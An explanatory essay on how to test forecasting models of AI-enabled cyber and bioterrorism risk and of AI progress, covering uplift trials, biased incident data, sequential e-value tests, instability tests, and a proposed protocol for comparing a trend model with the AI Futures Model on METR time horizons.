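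The model's estimates of total loss are too uncertain for observed losses to test it well. The simulated experts' 90% range for yearly losses in the ransomware scenario was $9 million to $1.7 billion with the best AI of late 2025, and $30 million to $2.9 billion with AI that can solve every task in both benchmarks. If both distributions are roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, even a perfectly measured year of losses would typically favour the correct distribution by a Bayes factor of only about 1.2. Murray and colleagues warn against using the exact numbers for decisions.

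### What a trial can settle

Randomised trials, often called uplift studies, can measure part of AI's effect. Researchers give some people an AI system, give others only ordinary tools such as the internet, and compare how well the two groups do at a task relevant to an attack.

The model in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the annual probability that an individual or a very small group causes an epidemic. The estimate rises from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI passes two thresholds. The first is raising, in a trial, the share of science and engineering graduates who can synthesise an influenza virus by 10 percentage points from a baseline of about 1%. The second is helping people write attack plans that an expert panel finds satisfactory.

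A trial with about 90 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 11%. The final probabilities are much harder to test, because it would take 350 years without the event for the evidence to favour an annual probability of 0.15% over one of 1.0% by 20 to 1.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest and longest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. Access to AI did not help novices complete the main sequence of tasks. But few people in either group completed it, so the result is not strong evidence that AI has no effect. Exploratory analyses suggested that people with AI got further through the procedures. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI system. The trial used AI systems from mid-2025, so it provides little evidence about those of late 2026.

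Studies on computers are easier to run but further from the real task. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes tests in which ten people without a scientific background answered written questions and 47 people with a scientific background did programming tasks. People can succeed at both without the hands-on skill that laboratory work requires.

No trial can measure the other inputs to Righetti's model, such as how many people would attempt an attack (about 0.03 per million science and engineering graduates a year in the model) and how often the authorities would stop them. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model, and their median estimates were a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. The similarity to the model's own estimates is only modest support for it, because the reviewers had read the same analysis. Earlier expert forecasts in this area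 have also been hard to learn from. Righetti cites a 2005 survey that put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%, a forecast that gets the same Brier score whether or not an attack happens.

### Near misses in cybersecurity

Cybersecurity has far more near misses than biology, and the ransomware model predicts how many there should be. Of its 2,000 attempts a year, 1,200 should get into a company's network, 420 should gain administrator access and 128 should succeed completely. So about 11% of break-ins should end in a completed attack. A representative sample of 100 break-ins could test this without decades of waiting. If 25 of them were completed attacks, the baseline model would clearly be wrong. Repeating the test as AI improves would show which steps are getting easier.

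A representative sample is hard to get. Suppose the model is exactly right, but companies report 90% of completed attacks and only 20% of failed break-ins. The records would then contain 115 completed attacks and 214 failed ones, so 35% of recorded break-ins would be completed attacks, and the correct model would seem wrong by a factor of three. Changes in reporting can also create false trends. If companies began reporting 30% of failed break-ins instead of 20%, the recorded number would grow by half even if the actual number stayed the same.

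Comparing two lists of incidents can help estimate how many are missing. If one list has 60 incidents, another has 50, and 20 appear in both, the second list contains a third of the incidents in the first. If it also contains a third of all incidents, there were about 150 in total. This assumes the lists are independent, but famous incidents tend to appear in both, which makes the estimate too low.

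AI's role is even harder to record. Jackson and colleagues point out that the main databases of software flaws usually don't note whether AI was involved, even when other sources confirm that it was. Estimates of damage also differ widely between sources. As criminals adopt AI for routine work, researchers will lose the baseline of attacks made without it and will be able to get one only from trials.

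Incident data give limited support to expert rankings of risk. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares a large collection of incidents with a well-known list in which practitioners rank, by vote, the ten main security risks in applications built on language models. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between the two, was about 0.20, with an interval that included zero. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. For example, if chance would produce 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.20 means 60% agreement.

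This is a reason for caution about models that rely on expert judgement, but it doesn't prove the experts wrong. They may have ranked some risks highly because the consequences would be severe, while the incident data mainly reflect how often incidents happen and get reported. The comparison also can't test the ransomware model's figures, because it covers attacks on AI applications and the model covers criminals' use of AI.

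*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes testing a risk model more directly, by giving it the data available before a newly discovered AI-assisted attack campaign and checking whether it predicts the campaign. The paper's examples of such campaigns include GTG-1002, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The test would also need to include periods and targets without such campaigns, because otherwise a model that always predicts an attack would get a perfect score.

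### When a warning prevents the event

Jackson and colleagues describe a more basic dilemma. A catastrophe model is supposed to help people avoid the outcomes needed to validate it, so an accurate model can seem wrong because people acted on it. Suppose an alarming model gives a 40% chance of a major attack on hospitals this year, while a reassuring one gives 5%. Hospitals respond to the alarming forecast by fixing the flaw, and no attack occurs. Scoring the original forecasts then favours the reassuring model by about 1.6 to 1, because it gave a 95% chance of no attack and the alarming model gave 60%.

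It would be fairer to compare forecasts that are conditional on what people do. If the alarming model gave a 40% chance without the repair and 4% with it, and the reassuring model gave 5% either way, a quiet year after the repair barely favours either. But conditional forecasts also make it easy for modellers to claim every quiet year as a success, so they need to state in advance which action would lower the risk and by how much.

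Murray and colleagues left defenders' responses out of their model, so its forecasts apply only if attackers adopt AI and defenders don't adapt. In practice defenders will adapt, so losses below the forecast could mean either that defences improved or that AI helped criminals less than expected.

Banks face a similar problem, because traders change their positions during the day. The Basel Committee requires banks to compare their forecasts both with the actual result and with the result they would have had if they had kept the previous day's closing positions. A cybersecurity equivalent would be to run new attack tools against a copy of last year's defences. That can show whether the attacks would have worked, but not whether criminals would have tried them.

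Warnings can sometimes provide a natural experiment. If an agency can't warn every company at once, it can choose at random whom to warn first and use the companies still waiting as a comparison group. If the model predicts that warnings will cut the share of companies attacked successfully from 10% to 5%, about 430 companies in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But deliberately delaying a warning about a serious danger would be hard to justify. Comparing companies that acted on a warning with those that ignored it is a poor substitute, because the companies that ignored it probably had weaker security to begin with.

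A published forecast can also make the event it describes more likely. Jackson and colleagues warn that too much detail about an attack scenario could help attackers. They favour giving the sensitive parts only to trusted bodies. Outsiders then can't check the forecast unless one of those bodies keeps a dated copy and scores it later.

Forecasting attempted attacks as well as harm would avoid part of the problem. Repairing a flaw stops attacks from succeeding, but attackers keep trying for a while, so an accurate warning should still be followed by a rise in blocked attacks. If attempts never increase, either the model overestimated the threat or the repair became known quickly enough to deter attackers.

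## How should models be compared while outcomes are still arriving?

The Diebold-Mariano test assumes that modellers collect a fixed number of outcomes and then test once. But AI forecasts come due over several years, and modellers will want to rerun the test after each outcome. If they stop as soon as the difference is significant, they will get too many false positives, because each test is another chance to find a significant difference by luck.

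Suppose two models are equally accurate, and someone runs an ordinary test for a difference at the 5% level every quarter, using all the results so far. Even with plenty of data each quarter, the chance of at least one false positive is 8% after two tests, 14% after five and 25% after 20. If the testing never stops, the chance approaches 100%. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated 600 probability forecasts and a test with a nominal 5% false positive rate. Testing after 150, 300, 450 and 600 forecasts raised the rate to 12%. People can also test repeatedly without noticing, by trying a comparison on a small part of the data and continuing only if it looks promising.

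### Multiplying probability ratios

An e-value measures evidence against a hypothesis. It is never negative, and its average is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. To get one for two forecasting models, divide the probability that model A gave to each outcome by the probability that model B gave to it, and multiply the ratios as the outcomes arrive:

E = [*p*A(*y*1)/*p*B(*y*1)] × [*p*A(*y*2)/*p*B(*y*2)] × …

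If model A assigns each event a probability of 70% and model B assigns 50%, each event that happens multiplies E by 1.4, and each one that fails to happen multiplies it by 0.6. After two events that happen and one that doesn't, E is 1.18. E is the Bayes factor between the two models, and its logarithm is B's total log score minus A's.

If B is correct, each outcome *y* occurs with probability *p*B(*y*), so the average of the next ratio is the sum of *p*B(*y*) × *p*A(*y*)/*p*B(*y*), which is 1. The product therefore behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets. If this gambler planned to stop at $20 and had more than a 5% chance of reaching it, the average final wealth would be more than $1, which is impossible with fair bets. The mathematician Jean Ville proved the general result in 1939. Modellers can therefore check the product after every outcome and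 reject B if it ever reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of doing so if B is correct.

They can reject A in the same way if the product falls to 1/20. Two different models can't both be exactly right, so the chance of rejecting a correct one is still at most 5%.

Rejecting B doesn't show that A is right. In the example, the product tends to grow whenever the true frequency is above about 60%, so B would eventually be rejected even if that frequency were 65%.

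Multiplying ratios can overstate the evidence when outcomes are correlated. Suppose one new AI system settles nine benchmark questions at once, and all nine events happen. Multiplying nine ratios of 1.4 gives 20.7, enough to reject B. But if the nine results always go the same way, B's forecasts imply a 50% chance that all nine events happen. The modellers should instead use each model's probability for the whole set of results, which they can estimate from simulated runs. Without those runs, they can average the nine ratios and count the set as a single factor of 1.4, because an average of e-values is also an e-value.

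### How many outcomes it takes

The logarithm of the product grows, on average, by the expected log ratio of each outcome. If A says 70%, B says 50% and A is right, this is

0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.5) = 0.236 − 0.153 = 0.082

The logarithm of 20 is 3.0, so reaching it takes 3.0/0.082, or about 36 independent outcomes. If A says 90% and is right, the expected log ratio is

0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368

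and about eight outcomes are enough. The next table keeps B at 50%:

| A says | Outcomes to reject B, if A is right | Outcomes to reject A, if B is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 149 | 147 |
| 70% | 36 | 34 |
| 80% | 16 | 13 |
| 90% | 8 | 6 |

Doubling the gap between the forecasts cuts the number of outcomes needed to roughly a quarter. These figures assume the product grows at its average rate, but the real wait varies a lot. In the 70% case, there is an even chance of finishing within about 30 outcomes and an 80% chance of finishing within about 55.

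Suppose two models forecast a quantity using normal distributions with the same standard deviation. The test needs about six outcomes if the means are one standard deviation apart, and about 96 if they are a quarter of a standard deviation apart.

### Comparing scores instead of probabilities

The product tests whether B's probabilities are exactly right, which nobody expects of a model of AI progress. It may be more useful to ask which model scores better.

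Henzi and Ziegel's test starts from the hypothesis that B is at least as good as A every time, given what is known when the models make their forecasts. Each outcome contributes the factor

1 + λ(B's loss − A's loss)/*M*

Here *M* is how much lower B's loss would be than A's if the outcome favored B, and λ is a stake between 0 and 1, chosen before the outcome. Suppose A says 90%, B says 50% and the loss is the Brier score. B's loss is 0.24 higher than A's if the event happens and 0.56 lower if it doesn't, so *M* is 0.56. If the true probability is 90%, as A says, the best stake is two thirds, and the factor is 1.29 if the event happens and 0.33 if it doesn't.

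Those factors equal 0.9/0.7 and 0.1/0.3, so the test in effect compares A's 90% with 70%, the midpoint of the two forecasts. Under the Brier score, B does at least as well as A whenever the true probability is 70% or less, which makes B harder to reject. Reaching 20 takes about 26 outcomes instead of eight, or about 139 instead of 36 if A forecasts 70%.

Choe and Ramdas (2021) point out in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* that rejecting this hypothesis shows only that A was better at some point. If A were slightly better on Sundays and much worse on every other day, a powerful enough test would still reject the hypothesis. Henzi and Ziegel accept that their hypothesis is strong and recommend the test for checking a new method against an established one.

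Choe and Ramdas instead compare average scores, using a confidence sequence. This is a series of intervals, one after each outcome, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true average difference up to that point. The simplest version for the Brier score is the observed average difference plus or minus

√[(*t* + ρ) ln((*t* + ρ)/(α²ρ))] / *t*

where *t* is the number of outcomes, α is 0.05, and ρ is a constant, set in advance, that determines when the interval is narrowest relative to its sample size. If the modellers set it for 100 outcomes, the margin at that point is 0.30, compared with 0.20 for an ordinary interval that makes the same cautious assumption about variance. After eight outcomes the margin is at least 1.07, and a difference in Brier scores can't exceed 1, so the interval rules out nothing. Choe and Ramdas's main version uses the observed variance and is often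 much narrower.

A test of the method on 25,165 baseball games compared the betting market's probabilities with those of the website FiveThirtyEight. The interval for the market's advantage in Brier score was 0.0006 to 0.0027, and it excluded zero from about the 10,000th game. The corresponding e-value was 2,979, above the threshold of 40. The threshold is 40 instead of 20 because the test can favor either forecaster, and either verdict would be a mistake if the two were equally good.

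The intervals need a loss with an upper limit, which squared error in doublings doesn't have. The simplest solution is to turn the forecast into yes-or-no questions.

Overlapping forecasts slow all these tests. For quarterly forecasts made a year ahead, Henzi and Ziegel split the outcomes into four series, so that forecasts within a series don't overlap. They multiply the factors within each series and average the four products. With this method, if A gives a probability of 90%, B gives 50% and A's probability is correct, even the faster probability-ratio test takes about eight years, instead of two for forecasts made a quarter ahead. Modellers also can't withdraw pending forecasts, so before stopping a test early they have to check that the result would stand however those forecasts turn out.

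These comparisons don't show whether either model is good. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) provides e-values for testing whether a single model's probabilities are calibrated. Running that test alongside the comparison would help show whether the better model is also badly wrong.

### Choosing the questions by simulation

Since disagreement sets the speed, modellers should choose the questions on which their models disagree most. The gap in percentage points is a poor guide to this. Forecasts of 55% and 46% need about 184 outcomes to separate if the first is right, while 1% and 10% need only about 42. The expected log ratio is the right measure, and modellers can estimate it before any outcome arrives:

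1. Run each model thousands of times from the same starting date, and add realistic measurement error to each run.
2. For each candidate question, count the share of runs in which the answer is yes. These shares are the models' probabilities.
3. Calculate the expected log ratio twice, once assuming that each model is right, and keep the smaller figure.
4. Divide by the number of years until the answer is known.

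Here is how this might look for a trend model and a structural model, with invented shares:

| Question about the record task time horizon | Trend model | Structural model | Expected log ratio | Per year of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will it rise within six months? | 98% | 99% | 0.003 | 0.006 |
| Will it be at least 8 times today's in one year? | 50% | 65% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Will it be at least 100 times today's in two years? | 20% | 75% | 0.67 | 0.33 |
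| Will it grow faster in the second year than in the first? | 50% | 90% | 0.37 | 0.18 |

The question with the quickest answer provides almost no evidence, while the one about 100-fold growth provides about seven times as much per year as the one about 8-fold growth. Even if the four answers were independent, the log ratios would add up to only 1.08 after two years, against a target of 3.0. That is a product of about 3, when the target is 20. Because the answers are correlated, the modellers should go back to the simulated runs, calculate the joint product for each, and count how often it reaches 20. If it rarely does, they need more questions, probably including some about other quantities that both models predict.

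Yes-or-no questions also discard information. When two normal forecasts are one standard deviation apart, it takes about ten outcomes to tell them apart with a question set halfway between them, compared with six using the full distributions. If two models have the same median but different spreads, asking whether the result will exceed the median will never separate them. With standard deviations of half a doubling and one doubling, comparing the full distributions would separate them after about nine outcomes if the narrower one is right.

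### When the better model changes

A structural model of AI might forecast no better than a trend until AI does much of the research, and then forecast much better. A test of average accuracy can miss such a change. *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* (Rossi, 2021) shows this for the US Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts, which were too low in the 1970s and too high for two decades after 1980. The errors cancelled out, so a standard test for bias did not detect them (p = 0.81). A version of the test that examined one stretch of years at a time did detect bias.

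The fluctuation test, which Giacomini and Rossi (2010), in *Forecast comparisons in unstable environments*, introduced, does the same for two rival models. It moves a window of *m* outcomes along the record and calculates

*F* = (sum of the loss differentials in the window) / (σ√*m*)

where σ is their long-run standard deviation. The largest value, ignoring its sign, has to exceed a threshold that allows for the number of windows. At the 5% level this is 2.78 if each window covers half the record and 3.18 if it covers a fifth, compared with 1.96 for a single ordinary test.

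With two years of quarterly data, the test can't detect a change of leader. If one model wins every quarter of the first year and the other wins every quarter of the second by the same amount, *F* is only 2. Without any noise, *F* takes four years to reach 2.78. If the differentials instead have a standard deviation of 0.47, like the invented ones earlier, and their average switches from −0.4 to 0.4 halfway through, *F* takes about ten years to reach 2.9.

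*Model Selection and Forecast Comparison in Unstable Environments* (Giacomini and Rossi, 2009), an earlier version of their paper, includes a warning for anyone comparing a structural model with a trend. It compares a well-known structural model of the European economy with purely statistical ones by how well each fitted the data in a moving window. The structural model seemed to improve dramatically from the early 1990s, but Giacomini and Rossi had removed the long-run trend from the data using the whole sample, including later years. When they removed it separately within each window, the advantage disappeared, and one of the statistical models did better for most of the period.

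The fluctuation test suits gradual changes. Giacomini and Rossi's one-time reversal test suits a single abrupt switch and also estimates when it happened. Both tests work poorly for very short episodes. Iacone, Rossini and Viselli (*Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time*, 2024) proved that one enormous loss differential pushes the absolute value of the Diebold-Mariano statistic towards 1, because it raises both the average and the standard error. When they included the COVID-19 quarters, forecasts of US GDP that had clearly beaten a naive rule no longer beat it significantly.

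They recommend leaving such episodes out of the main comparison and testing them separately. With AI, that could remove exactly the quarters that a structural model is meant to predict, so the separate result deserves as much prominence as the main one. That result will be weak evidence at first. Their test for a single unusual period is whether its loss differential is further from the average than nearly all the earlier ones. With seven earlier quarters, the newest would be the most extreme one time in eight by chance alone.

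*Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) searches over periods of any length, rather than a fixed window, and over several forecast horizons at once. This avoids guessing how long a model's advantage will last, but a wider search is more likely to find an advantage that arose by chance, so it needs a stricter threshold.

E-values offer another way to handle a late improvement. If a structural model starts badly and the product of its e-values falls to 0.1, the product has to rise 200-fold to reach 20, even if the model has since become excellent. Modellers can avoid this by averaging eight products, one starting each quarter for two years, and counting each as 1 until it starts. One product can then bring the average to 20 by itself if it reaches 160. If A forecasts 90%, B forecasts 50% and 90% is the correct probability, that takes about 14 outcomes, compared with eight for a single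 product to reach 20. Modellers need fewer outcomes if they name the condition in advance, for example by counting only forecasts made after AI's measured contribution to research passes a set level. Henzi and Ziegel's test allows such conditions, provided that everyone knows, when the forecasts are made, whether the conditions hold.

### A protocol for a trend model and a structural model

A trend model that extends the record task time horizon at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months could be compared with the AI Futures Model. Each model's developers would first freeze a version by depositing its code, data, parameters and simulated runs in a dated public archive. The AI Futures Model's forecasters each use different parameters, so they would need to register separate versions or a fixed mixture of them.

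Next, the groups would define the outcome. A good choice is the growth in the record over each half-year, measured in doublings, with both records based on the same tasks and method. ErnestScribbler found that errors in human completion times affect growth much less than the level, so growth is the safer measure. The groups should also name the estimate they will use, such as METR's published central figure, because the more flexible curve that Nguyen and Fithian fitted gives different results. They would then say which tasks count. The AI Futures Model depends on research taste, so a second outcome based on work that is hard to check, such as choosing a research direction, would test it better than the first.

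The groups also need a fallback, because the measure may not last. If METR changes its tasks, the groups could use the new ones, provided METR has retested the earlier record-holder on them. If METR stops publishing, the groups could convert the gain in the ECI to doublings, using a formula registered at the start.

Dropping a result because the tasks were too easy would bias the comparison towards the model that predicts slower progress, since this happens mostly when progress is fast. Suppose METR can say only that a system's time horizon is above 16 hours, and the trend model gave that a 60% chance while the structural model gave it 90%. The result still favours the structural model, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5.

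Each group then publishes a full probability distribution for METR's figure, including measurement error. Each distribution should spread a few percent of its probability over a very wide range, so that one faulty measurement can't determine the result. The groups use the log score as the loss, update the product every half-year, and reject a model if the product reaches 20 in its rival's favour. They also set an end date and commit to publishing the product even if it is inconclusive. The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so the groups must agree in advance what would break that assumption, such as a legal cap on training, and stop counting results from the date it happens.

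The next table shows an invented first year. Growth is in doublings, and every forecast has a standard deviation of 0.8.

| Half-year | Trend forecast | Structural forecast | Outcome | Ratio for the structural model | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2027 | 1.67 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| July to December 2027 | 1.67 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.24 | 4.4 |

The structural model was almost exactly right both times, but the product is still far below 20. If the forecasts stay as far apart as they were in the second half-year and the structural model is right, the product will grow by a factor of about 2.7 every six months and should reach 20 around the end of 2028.

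The AI Futures Project will probably update its model before then. The groups should continue scoring the January version from its current product and start the new version at 1, because its makers have already seen the earlier outcomes. The groups can also keep a separate product that uses the newest version published before each outcome, which tests the team's skill at forecasting and revising rather than a particular model.

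If a team runs ten versions of its model against the same trend model, the chance that at least one of them rejects a correct trend model by luck could be as high as 50%. Averaging the ten products brings that maximum back to 5%, but if only one version does well, its product has to reach 200 to reject the trend model.
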